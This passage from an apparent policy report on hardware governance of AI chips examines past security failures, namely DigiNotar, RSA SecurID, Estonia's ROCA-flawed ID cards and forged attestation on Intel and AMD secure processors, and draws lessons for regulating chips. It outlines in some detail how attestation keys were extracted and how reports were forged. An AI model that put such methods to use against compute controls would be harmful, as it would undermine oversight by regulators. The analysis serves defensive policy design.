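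The state kept its confidence in certificates after this serious breach and considered relying on them more heavily. By March 2012, a minister had told parliament about tighter security requirements, annual penetration tests and on-site inspections (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2012). The minister said users would also need to consider keeping a spare certificate from a second supplier, and planned to study whether public bodies could be required to use PKIoverheid.

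### What happened to the certificate system

The breach damaged the reputation of the wider system. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, subtitled its paper *Operation Black Tulip* "Certificate authorities lose authority", and Fox-IT thought the public had lost some trust in web certificates generally. But browsers kept the same basic system and continued to accept the other authorities. Logica, a consultancy studying alternatives for the Dutch government, saw no replacement for the technology in sight. Only the narrowest of the four outcomes distinguished earlier occurred, since people stopped trusting one company's certificates but kept using everyone else's.

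The most important reform was Certificate Transparency, which makes public the certificates that authorities issue. Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, published its standard as RFC 6962 in June 2013. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits a preliminary version to several public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours, and the authority attaches these promises to the finished certificate. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates with too few promises. Anyone can search the logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

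The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but can't change or delete them without detection. A log computes a hash of every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of n entries, the operator only has to supply about log₂(n) hashes, or roughly 30 for a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

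Browsers took years to enforce the requirement. Chrome applied it to a premium class of certificates in 2015 and to all publicly trusted certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, but desktop Firefox did not enforce it until February 2025.

The logs can make detection much faster, and it no longer depends on a victim noticing something strange, but someone has to watch the logs. In September 2015 Google found in them an unauthorised certificate for google.com from Symantec, one of the largest authorities, and announced the discovery four days after Symantec had created the certificate. DigiNotar's false Google certificate had gone undetected for seven weeks. In September 2025, however, the internet company Cloudflare reported that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking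 up websites. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring had failed to raise an alert, and the company learned of them from outsiders about 18 months after the first was issued in February 2024. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, and among the major browser and system makers only Microsoft trusted Fina.

A chipmaker could log its device certificates in the same way, and verifiers could reject any chip whose certificate was missing from the log. This would make it harder for a thief, or the manufacturer itself, to create fake chips in secret. A website's owner knows which of its certificates are genuine, but a fake chip has no owner with a reason to complain, so someone would have to compare the log with factory and sales records. After a theft, the log could also provide the record of genuine keys needed for recertification.

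### Would the same conditions protect AI chips?

DigiNotar's customers could switch to other certificate authorities. The Dutch government already used other suppliers, and a website could install a new authority's certificate on the same server. By contrast, only Nvidia certifies that an H100 is genuine. If Nvidia's root key became untrustworthy, the chip's owner could not switch to another company's certificate unless a second body had already recorded or certified the chip's key. Designers could arrange this at the factory, and it seems a cheap precaution.

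Symantec is probably a better guide than DigiNotar to how governments would treat a dominant chipmaker. Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, by Google's count. After further failures, Google announced in 2017 that it would gradually stop trusting them, and it finished in October 2018, which gave websites time to move. A regulator that depended on one manufacturer for most of its reports would be harmed more by a compromise, but would also find the manufacturer harder to abandon. It would therefore have a similar reason to tolerate a compromised root while the company repaired it.

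Browser makers could also remove DigiNotar without its consent, through an ordinary software update. The same is largely true of the root that certifies an AI chip, since a regulator could stop accepting it within days. Honest owners could then prove nothing with their chips until the manufacturer recertified them, and the week's delay that the Dutch government won from Microsoft suggests that they would press for more time. A compromised firmware-signing root is much harder to deal with, because revoking it depends on each chip's owner, and a smuggler has good reason to refuse, unlike an Iranian Gmail user offered the browser update.

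The web's dependence on certificates is the hardest condition to reproduce. Banks, shops and governments needed encrypted connections for their own purposes, and abandoning the system would have stopped much of their online business. AI chips can train models without location checks or licences, and many owners would prefer that. Governments could fall back on inspections and sales records, even if these worked less well. Attestation itself has stronger support, because cloud customers use it to check that a chip will protect their data. If the governance functions shared its keys and certificates, those customers would probably want the manufacturer to repair the keys and certificates after a compromise, but they would have no similar reason to want the location checks or licences back.

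## Compromised security hardware that stayed in use: SecurID tokens and Estonian identity cards

DigiNotar's customers could install another authority's certificate on servers they already owned. Repair is harder when the unsafe secret is inside millions of small devices that people carry, as happened with SecurID login tokens in 2011 and Estonia's national identity cards in 2017. Nobody stole a root key in either case, yet a whole generation of devices became unsafe at once, and both products still stayed in use.

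### The secrets behind 40 million login tokens

A SecurID token is a key fob sold by the American security company RSA. As Ladkin explained in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (2021), the fob displays a six-digit code that changes about every 60 seconds. Each token holds its own secret number, called a seed, and computes the code from the seed and the current time. The employer's login server has a copy of the seed and does the same calculation, so it can tell whether the person logging in has the token. Users also type a password or PIN, so a thief who steals only the fob can't get in.

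A verifier can check an AI chip's report with only a public key, but a SecurID server needs the seed to check a code. Every seed must therefore exist in at least two places, the token and the server. RSA, then owned by the data storage company EMC, also had seeds on its own network. The method for turning a seed into a code was already public, so only the secrecy of the seeds protected the codes.

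Hackers broke into that network in early 2011. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, published ten years later, when former staff were free of their confidentiality agreements, attributes the theft to Chinese spies. RSA announced the breach on 17 March 2011 and admitted that the hackers had taken information about SecurID that might "reduce the effectiveness of a current two-factor authentication implementation", but it did not publicly say what the information was. Sophos, another security company, reported that EMC had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission it expected no material impact on its finances.

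RSA remained vague for months. Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, reviewed the company's public statements from March to June and rated them poor on what the hackers had taken, how much of it, and which customers were affected. In June, sources close to RSA told the news site Ars Technica that the hackers had obtained seeds. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said the company had withheld details because they would have shown the hackers how to carry out further attacks, according to Darknet (2011), a security blog that relayed the story. His reason has some merit if the hackers had the seeds but did not yet know how to match them to particular users. But withholding the details also kept customers from judging their own risk. A customer who knew that the seeds had been stolen would have known that only passwords still protected its network.

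Lockheed Martin, a large American defence contractor, was one of the customers at risk and suffered an attack that spring. Coviello described an attack on a major defence contractor as the only confirmed use of the stolen information, but the connection may be less certain. Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, a commentary on WIRED's article, notes that Lockheed and the National Security Agency claimed Chinese spies used the seeds, and treats this claim as an example of how hard it is to attribute a breach.

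RSA offered replacement tokens on 6 June, 81 days after it announced the breach. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* (2011) reported that RSA would replace nearly all of the roughly 40 million tokens in use. Sophos read RSA's notice more narrowly and pointed out that some customers would get extra monitoring of suspicious logins instead.

The cost figures fit the narrower reading. According to Infosecurity Magazine, EMC put the cost of helping customers at $66.3 million for April to June 2011, and its chief financial officer said the money had gone on monitoring transactions and replacing tokens. Computerworld reported that EMC's quarterly filing showed a reserve of $81.3 million on 30 June, which the company expected to last until it had substantially finished the work at the end of the year. Some costs may be included in both figures. The reserve comes to about $2 for each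 of the 40 million tokens, so either RSA could make and ship tokens very cheaply or it expected many of the old ones to stay in use. Neither figure includes what EMC spent on securing its own systems.

RSA kept selling SecurID, but it is unclear how many customers left. DigiNotar's parent, VASCO, sold competing login tokens and may have gained some of those customers, but its revenue figures don't list them separately. Leaving RSA would also have been a lot of work, because an employer would have had to buy another system, connect it to its servers and hand out new tokens, while RSA was offering replacements that worked with the employer's existing system.

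Like DigiNotar, RSA was secretive after a serious breach, but RSA survived, probably partly because a few browser makers could cut off DigiNotar everywhere with a software update. No one had that power over RSA, and each customer had to decide whether to keep using its tokens.

### How Estonia's private keys became computable

Estonia's identity card contains a chip that stores private keys. Citizens use the card to log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services, sign contracts and vote online. The flaw affected the card's keys for the RSA cipher. The company that makes SecurID tokens is named after that cipher, but the flaw was unrelated to the SecurID theft.

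An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key. If a chip picks its primes at random, no existing computer can do this for a 2,048-bit N. But the code that the German manufacturer Infineon had put on the chips used a shortcut, and every prime it generated had the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

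where M is the product of the first 126 primes, and k and a are the only parts that vary from key to key. M is 971 bits long and p only 1,024, so k can have no more than about 53 bits. An attacker can guess a and then use Coppersmith's method, a known technique for finding a factor of N from partial information about it, to recover the rest. Guessing every possible a would still take far too long. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a smaller number in place of M would also work, which cut the guesses to a practical number. They called the attack ROCA, for Return of Coppersmith's Attack.

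*Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions*, an investigation by the Estonian newspaper Postimees, reported that breaking one card would take up to 140 years on a single rented processor, compared with more than six quadrillion years for a sound key of the same length. Attackers can split the guesses across machines, so about 51,000 processors could finish in a day. Experts at the time estimated that breaking every faulty card would cost €60 billion, or around €80,000 per card. That is too expensive for ordinary fraud, but perhaps not for a foreign intelligence service targeting a particular minister.

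The attacker needs only the card's public key, so a flaw like ROCA in AI chips would expose every chip that had used the same generator, without the attacker touching any of them. Estonia's information system authority, RIA, estimated in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that ROCA affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including those in several countries' identity documents and in the security modules of Lenovo and HP computers. AI chipmakers that adopt a shared security design could likewise inherit a shared flaw.

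### From a quiet summer to a public warning

From September 2017, Estonia handled the ROCA vulnerability largely openly, and it has a reputation for doing so. Letters obtained by Postimees make the preceding months look much worse. The researchers had told Infineon about it on 1 February. Infineon told Gemalto, which made the cards, on 14 June, 133 days later, and Gemalto told the Estonian authorities the next day. Austria had already shut down its affected cards on 9 June, and Estonian officials learned of this from separate sources on 19 June.

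Estonia did not act on the warning. The officials and the company later said they had lacked concrete information. The newspaper suspected they wanted to protect the country's reputation, since Estonia was about to take over the EU Council presidency with its digital state as a main theme. The authorities were also keeping quiet about a different weakness. A University of Tartu researcher had found it that spring and used it to forge a signature, and officials had quietly closed some cards in May and June, according to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*.

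On 30 August the Czech researchers contacted RIA themselves, and this time the government moved quickly. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas announced the flaw on 5 September, said that it affected about 750,000 cards, and advised people to switch to Mobile-ID, a similar service that runs on a phone's SIM card. Officials also closed the public database of the cards' public keys, because those keys were all an attacker needed to start an attack. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian think tank, reported at the time that banks, shops and government services still accepted the cards.

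Estonia took 82 days after Gemalto's warning to tell the public, almost exactly as long as RSA took to offer new tokens. The RSA thieves already had the seeds, and they may have used them against Lockheed before replacements were available. By contrast, RIA knows of no one who used ROCA to abuse an Estonian identity, so the government seems to have been lucky as well as quick to act in September.

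### Updating half a million cards from home

*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, an Estonian software firm that worked on the solution, reports that engineers quickly settled on how to repair the cards, mainly because there were no alternatives. The card's chip could also run elliptic-curve cryptography, which ROCA did not affect, so the cards would generate new elliptic-curve keys and the state would certify them. Writing and testing the software and getting service providers' systems to accept the new kind of key took the longest.

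Cardholders could install the update from any computer with an internet connection and a card reader. According to the University of Tartu, Estonia had used remote updates before, including one earlier in 2017 to replace certificates that relied on an outdated hash function. The process had therefore been tested, and some cardholders had already used it.

On 3 November, after the researchers had published their method, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Holders could not use these cards online until they updated them, whereas other countries revoked their certificates outright. By the end of March 2018, Estonians had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those that people used online, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government then revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 others, most of which nobody had used online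 for a year. Old signatures remained valid because their time stamps proved that they predated the discovery of the flaw.

The dispute over who should pay lasted longer than the repair. Postimees estimated that the crisis cost the state at least €4 million directly and at least as much again in working hours. The police first claimed €20 million from Gemalto, but the claim became hard to defend once it emerged that the company had warned officials in June. By summer 2018 the two sides were discussing compensation of about €1.5 million.

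The police abandoned those talks in September 2018 and sued Gemalto for €152 million over a different fault. The contract required each card's chip to generate its own private key, but Gemalto had generated some keys outside the chip and copied them in, according to *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* by ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. Anyone who kept a copy of a key could have impersonated the cardholder. ERR put the number of affected cards at more than 700,000, while Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported just over 70,000. The higher number is close to the total for ROCA and may come from confusing the two faults.

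Estonia kept its digital identity system, paid for another generation of cards and eventually went back to Gemalto, the manufacturer it had sued. The French company Thales bought Gemalto in 2019, and in 2026 it began supplying Estonia's new identity cards under an eight-year agreement. Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* reported that officials say they can upgrade the security of these cards without replacing them.

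### Did Estonians stop trusting the cards?

Online voting is the best available test of trust in the cards, because voters who distrusted them could use a paper ballot instead. People who needed to sign a contract or file a tax return had less choice. The day after Ratas's announcement, the National Electoral Committee decided to go ahead with online voting in the local elections that October.

The polling firm Kantar Emor surveyed 1,468 people between 8 and 14 September, when the news about the identity cards was fresh. The share who considered online voting necessary was 63.8%, down from 66.9% in April, according to ERR's *Survey*. The share who considered it unnecessary rose from 27.6% to 31.8%. Emor called the changes marginal. If the April poll was about the same size, the rise of 4.2 percentage points is slightly more than chance would normally produce, so a small number of people probably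 did change their minds. Online banking and tax filing depended on the same cards, and the share who considered them necessary stayed close to 100%. However, Emor asked about need rather than trust, so respondents could have called a service necessary while still worrying about it.

Mihkel Solvak, a political scientist at the University of Tartu, told ERR that he had expected online voting to suffer more. He also thought it might have reached its limit at about a third of votes, but figures from the electoral authorities show that the share later rose further. Turnout and the type of voter differ between local and parliamentary elections, so results are best compared between elections of the same kind.

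| Share of votes cast online | Last election before the flaw | First election after it | Later elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 21.2% (2013) | 31.7% (2017) | 46.9% (2021), 45.8% (2025) |
| Parliamentary | 30.5% (2015) | 43.8% (2019) | 51.1% (2023) |

The 2017 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Voters knew about the flaw, but the cards still worked and the government had not yet suspended any certificates. Some people may have voted with Mobile-ID instead. The online share of the vote had been about 31% since 2014, then rose 12 points between 2017 and 2019, so the scare could have held it down for one election. If so, the effect was gone within a year and a half.

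Growing use of online voting doesn't prove that trust was rising. Solvak (2019), in *Online Elections*, found that trust in online voting had averaged nearly 70% since 2005, with no upward trend to match the growth in use. The new online voters were mostly people who already trusted the system but hadn't got round to trying it. In a panel survey before and after the 2014 European election, Solvak compared people who switched from paper to online voting with people who stayed with paper. The switchers started with an average trust of about 8 out of 10, and their trust rose only 0.27 points more than that of the paper voters, a difference well within the margin of error. Online voting could therefore grow for years in a country where many people trust it but haven't yet tried it, even if trust stayed flat or fell a little.

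Solvak's surveys are more direct evidence, and they suggest that politics damaged trust more than the flawed chip did. Trust was lowest after the 2013 local elections, when the Centre Party was campaigning against online voting and only slightly more than half of respondents trusted it. Four years later the party's leader, Ratas, was prime minister and had to reassure the public about the cards. The party with the most experience of attacking online voting therefore had a strong reason not to exploit the flaw, which may have helped trust survive.

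Trust fell significantly in 2023 without any comparable hardware failure. More than half of voters had just cast their ballots online, and the leader of EKRE, a nationalist opposition party, demanded a recount. Ehin and Solvak (2023), in *Valimiste ja valimistehnoloogia usaldamine* ("Trust in elections and election technology"), found a wide gap in trust between supporters of the winning and losing parties, and that many on the losing side had trusted the system less to begin with. Online voting was still in dispute in November 2026, when the Supreme Court overturned a decision to allow voting by mobile device in the 2027 parliamentary election (ERR, *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting*, 2026), but the case concerned a new way of voting online, not the cards.

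RIA credits Estonia's recovery to remote updates and suspension, and counts openness among the main lessons. A former president made a similar point in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017), contrasting Estonia with other countries that had said little about the same flaw. Openness in September probably helped, since people who knew about the flaw and how to fix it had less reason to suspect something worse. But newspapers later exposed the delay over ROCA and the secret about the forged signature, and online voting still rose sharply in 2019, so habit and confidence in the state may have mattered more. For *Creating trust and distrust in internet voting*, Romanov (2026) interviewed experts and studied how citizens sorted statements about online voting. He concluded that trust depends as much on political culture and transparent institutions as on how well the technology works.

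### Which repair would work for a fused key?

A fused key, like a SecurID seed but unlike an Estonian card's key, can't be changed once the device has left the factory. RSA could mail a customer a new fob for a few dollars. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so replacing a generation of chips early would be far more expensive.

Designers can make a chip more like the Estonian card by installing a spare key before it leaves the factory, as Caliptra does with its list of several public keys. Estonia's experience suggests that the spare should use a different algorithm. A second RSA key would not have helped an Estonian cardholder, because the same faulty generator would have produced it. Caliptra's optional quantum-resistant signatures offer this kind of protection, provided that verifiers can check them by the time they are needed.

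Estonia also had two advantages that a chip regulator might lack. ROCA did not affect the authority that certified the cards, so the state could still vouch for new keys. If a thief had a chipmaker's certifying root key, the regulator would first have to replace the root. Because each forgery was expensive, Estonia could also wait 59 days after announcing the flaw before suspending the cards. A thief with the root key could create fake chips for almost nothing, so the regulator would have to suspend trust much sooner, probably before a repair was ready.

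Estonians updated their identity cards because they wanted to keep using them, and about 30,000 cards in active use still missed the deadline. Chip smugglers would not have that reason to update. If the owners of 5% of a million chips refused an update, they would together have 50,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster.

Chipmakers could avoid the key-handling problems in both cases by having each chip generate its own private key and never release it, as long as the generator is sound. Attackers targeted RSA's seeds because the company kept them, and the keys Gemalto generated off-chip were dangerous because copies could have existed. A public log of chip certificates, like the one browsers now require for websites, could make a flawed generator more dangerous, because it would give attackers every public key at once. Estonia had to close its database for this reason. The log could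 instead publish a fingerprint of each key, which would still let a verifier confirm that a chip was on the list.

The slowest part of the Estonian response was getting the news to the government. Infineon knew about the flaw for more than four months before it told the card manufacturer, and RIA found that the official warning channels worked poorly for a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. An AI chip regulator would also depend on manufacturers to report problems, and they would have the same reasons as RSA to say as little as possible. A legal duty to report any suspected compromise within days, even a flaw with no known victims, would be a small burden and would give the regulator a chance to suspend certificates before an attacker could use them.

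## Secure processors whose attestation was broken, 2018–2026

Cloud companies already rent out processors that do much of what a governed AI chip would have to do. A hospital or an AI developer that puts sensitive data on someone else's server may want to hide it from whoever runs the server. Intel, AMD and Nvidia therefore make "confidential computing" processors, which seal off the customer's data and sign reports, called attestations, about the software they run. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found ways to pass off false reports as genuine, yet the products are still on sale. Buyers evidently tolerate broken attestation, but most of them trusted the people running the machines.

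### What researchers managed to forge

Intel's first product of this kind, SGX, protects a sealed-off part of a program called an enclave. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) extracted the keys that SGX processors use to sign their reports, and wrote that this affected millions of devices. To protect privacy, SGX processors signed as members of a group, so that nobody could trace a report to one machine, as van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain in *SoK*. This made the loss worse, because a key taken from one processor could be used to sign fake reports that were also untraceable. Intel issued a repair, but in 2020 *SGAxe* retrieved an attestation key again and passed fake enclaves off as genuine.

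AMD's rival product, SEV, protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how other researchers showed in 2019 that they could extract SEV's signing key and forge reports for any firmware version. The key was permanent, so firmware updates could not fix the problem. AMD designed replaceable keys for the next version, SEV-SNP, introduced with its third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan.

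In October 2025 a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that needs physical access to the server and under $1,000 of equipment. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the team's summary of its own work, describes taking attestation keys from Intel servers that still had Intel's top security rating. With those keys the team could sign reports for machines that had no protection. The attack worked against Intel's SGX and its newer protection for virtual machines, TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, the team extracted a customer's signing keys from a protected virtual machine. The team did not break any Nvidia key, but it passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine report from a different computer as its own.

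Four more findings followed in 2026. In May, Shen and Qin published a software-only way to extract the secret seed from which a Milan processor's attestation keys are derived. In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden could divert a customer's connection from a verified server to a compromised one. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Affected services included Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

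In September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used $159 of parts and brief physical access to a server to make a rogue virtual machine on Intel TDX pass as a trusted one. It was the first attack of its kind to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). *Mior* (2026) then produced false attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP without physical tampering, though the attacker must control the server's basic software, as its operator normally does. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that the researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and consider the two previous generations potentially affected. Both attacks made a genuine processor sign a false statement without stealing the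 signing key.

None of these attacks reached a manufacturer's root key. Everyone who checks an Intel attestation report relies on a single Intel root certificate, as the security company Fortanix points out, and Intel also uses that root to authenticate its list of insecure versions. Because the root key remained secure, Intel could recover from every break. A thief with that key could also issue a false list, so the recoveries described below provide little evidence about whether Intel could recover from a root key theft.

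### How vendors restore trust

Intel calls the procedure TCB recovery. The TCB, or "trusted computing base", consists of the parts of a processor and its firmware that must work correctly for its reports to be trustworthy. Intel first releases corrected firmware, which motherboard makers adapt to each of their products and the server's operator installs. The processor can then prove that it runs the new version. Intel also signs an updated list of the versions it considers insecure, and verifiers download the list and reject processors still running those versions.

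AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version. A Milan processor starts with a secret root seed and applies a one-way hash function H to it repeatedly, so that each result gives the seed for the version below:

s(v − 1) = H(s(v)), where s(255) is the root seed

A processor running firmware version 3 gets a key based on the secret s(3). Someone who steals s(3) can hash it to get s(2), but cannot reverse the hash to find s(4). If version 3 turns out to be flawed, AMD releases version 4 and verifiers stop accepting anything older, which makes the old key useless without anyone having to replace a chip. The real design repeats this for three layers of firmware.

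The procedure can work well. On 25 September 2024, Google reported a flaw in how AMD's server processors check updates to their internal code, and AMD fixed it on 17 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). The companies waited until 3 February 2025 to announce the flaw so that customers could install the fix first. AMD told customers they could confirm the fix through the attestation report itself.

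The weakness Shen and Qin demonstrated is much harder to repair, because anyone who has the root seed can calculate the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. Each Milan processor has its own seed, so an attacker must repeat the work on each one. But the code that runs first on these processors is permanent and does not block old firmware, so an owner can install a flawed release, extract the seed and then sign reports as if the latest version were running. AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack starts from a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that this flaw cannot be exploited on modern firmware. That answer is fair for an operator who keeps the firmware current, but it does not address one who deliberately installs an old release.

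Ordinary repairs are also slow. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six motherboard makers through six serious SGX flaws and found that they took about 52 days after disclosure to offer updates for half of their product lines. Owners then often had to install the updates by hand. Intel suggests that verifiers allow a grace period, since immediately rejecting unpatched machines could cut off a large share of their users. If a chip regulator did the same, smugglers' false reports would still pass for a couple of months.

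A manufacturer can revoke one stolen key quickly if it knows which key was stolen. The TEE.fail researchers set up a public bot that issued fake reports signed with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key and asked verifiers to download a revocation list issued after 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. It warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot would still accept the fakes because it contained an old copy of the list. Intel could act this quickly because the researchers had used the key openly, which a smuggler would not do.

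### The exclusion of physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its processors will resist an attacker who can open the server. In response to TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. A later fix would not be easy, because according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no firmware update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

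AMD does not apply the exclusion rigidly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another attack that needs physical access and that AMD does not promise to protect against, but AMD had released fixes for its main server processors by the end of 2025. It is also fixing Mior, which needs no physical access, and planned to send the platform update to server makers in December 2026.

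The exclusion partly reflects a deliberate trade-off. Early SGX processors for PCs had stronger memory protection, including a defence against replaying old data, but could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped those guarantees in its server processors to raise the limit to a terabyte. The trade-off made sense for guarded data centres, whose customers wanted to run large programs. But the cloud market has therefore been paying for hardware that is easier for its physical owner to attack, which makes it less suitable for export controls.

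### What customers did

Cloud providers kept selling these products. In March 2026, five months after TEE.fail, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS all offered SEV-SNP, and Azure and Google Cloud also offered TDX, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), which calls both technologies mature and ready for production. This is only modest evidence of demand, because a provider can keep offering a feature that few people use. But Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, described secure processors as present in virtually every cloud service, and in AI, finance and defence work.

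Specialists mostly treated the breaks as routine. Google published a security review of TDX that found several flaws and concluded that confidential computing, like other security measures, needs repeated refinement and additional safeguards. Google rents out TDX machines, so it had a reason to judge the technology favorably. After someone claimed to have extracted keys fused into certain SGX processors, the start-up Mithril Security told readers that no action was necessary and called continued research a sign of "a healthy security ecosystem". The absence of victims must have contributed to this calm reaction. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

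Flashbots develops BuilderNet, which uses TDX machines to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. After the TEE.fail team broke a copy of BuilderNet in a laboratory, Flashbots said that its real system needed no changes, because operators may run it only in approved clouds and must connect from approved internet addresses. Flashbots therefore relied on the cloud companies to keep attackers away from the hardware.

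Services that let strangers supply the hardware fared worse. Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private transactions, keeps copies of one master key in SGX enclaves on its members' machines. In 2022 van Schaik and colleagues joined the network with their own server, extracted the master key and showed that they could decrypt private data across the network. Chuang and colleagues later obtained the key by a different method. The network survived the first break, but its market value fell from about $150 million in October 2022 to $57 million at the time of the second attack. The fall may have had little to do with security, since cryptocurrency prices move for many reasons. After TEE.fail, several networks of this type began to require proof that a machine was in a secure cloud, or to approve processors individually.

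The clearest withdrawal was in home computers, where Intel dropped SGX from its Core desktop processors starting with the 11th generation, according to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022). PowerDVD, the only PC program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, had used SGX to hide the decryption keys from the PC's owner. Its maker, CyberLink, said it could no longer feasibly support those discs on newer processors. Security was already poor by then, because PowerDVD accepted unpatched machines rather than turn customers away, and van Schaik and colleagues extracted the disc keys.

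Intel more likely dropped SGX from its PC processors because few buyers wanted it than because researchers had broken it. It kept SGX in its server processors, which researchers had also attacked. Film studios wanted SGX to protect their discs, but they didn't buy the processors. Licence checks on AI chips would have the same problem, because the people who want the checks would not be the ones buying the chips.

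### Who the adversary was

Most cloud customers could dismiss the risk of a physical attack because the attacker would have had to be Microsoft, Google or Amazon, or someone who got past their guards. These companies have contracts and reputations to protect, and little to gain from soldering a device onto a customer's server. Under export controls, the suspected violator owns the building and can take a chip apart in private, ruin a few while practising, and spend months on the work. Access compelled by a government, which De Meulemeester and colleagues count among the realistic routes to a server, may be the main route for chips in a rival state.

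The market's survival is therefore weak evidence that chip governance would survive similar breaks. Secret Network and PowerDVD are closer comparisons, because the machine's owner was the potential attacker. Secret Network carried on after a serious breach, while PowerDVD lost the hardware it relied on, probably more because of demand than security. These two small cases are limited evidence, and neither involved a government that had based a policy on attestation reports.

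A regulator could also copy only part of the networks' response to TEE.fail. A location rule works for a blockchain because the network can refuse machines outside approved data centres. A smuggled AI chip can train a model without anyone's permission, unless it also carries an offline licence that its owner cannot defeat. A regulator could still approve and inspect the data centres that buy chips legally, and use the chips' reports to decide where to send inspectors. This would save some of the cost of inspections but would not replace them.

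After a run of cheap physical attacks, at least one firm that depends on attestation, Flashbots, started a project to build hardware that resists them. It wrote that it did not believe anything could make secure processors unnecessary. It named FlexHEG, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that Petrie and colleagues proposed for AI chips, as a related effort.

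## UN weapons inspection in Iraq: the hidden programme and the spying disclosures

Most cloud customers could tolerate broken attestation because they trusted the company running the server. States that inspect each other's weapons programmes lack that trust, and in Iraq inspection failed in two ways. Before 1991, Iraq built a nuclear weapons programme that international inspectors missed. In early 1999, American newspapers revealed that the United States had used a UN inspection body to eavesdrop on Iraq. A stolen chip key could cause either failure, since the inspected state could use it to send false reports, and a rival could use it to spy on the chips or shut them down.

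### What inspectors could see before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the UN, runs checks called safeguards. A state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the state's accounts with what they can count and measure, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. They look for a shortfall large enough to matter, which the IAEA sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of the uranium isotope used in weapons.

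These checks can work perfectly and still miss a state that makes its bomb material somewhere else. In November 1991 a British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's regular inspections of Iraq's declared sites had not indicated any significant diversion, although Iraq had got round the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* blamed the agency's mandate, which was only to detect the diversion of peaceful facilities and materials. Countries could refuse to let inspectors look for hidden ones.

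Iraq did some of the hidden work very close to the inspectors. Before the 1991 Gulf War they regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but saw only three or four buildings. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA's team in Iraq after the war, found "a whole, new area" where inspectors had never been and where Iraq had done most of its secret development work. A former participant interviewed by PNNL, a US national laboratory, recalled that the earlier inspectors were heavily escorted. High earth banks, built to protect against air attack, hid much of the site from them.

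Iraq's hidden nuclear programme was exposed only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and let inspectors in. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq's nuclear declaration of 27 April 1991 listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but no material beyond what Iraq had already declared under safeguards. An inspection team then traced undeclared uranium enrichment equipment to military camps. At one camp, guards refused to let the inspectors in at the front gate while a convoy tried to leave by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed the convoy.

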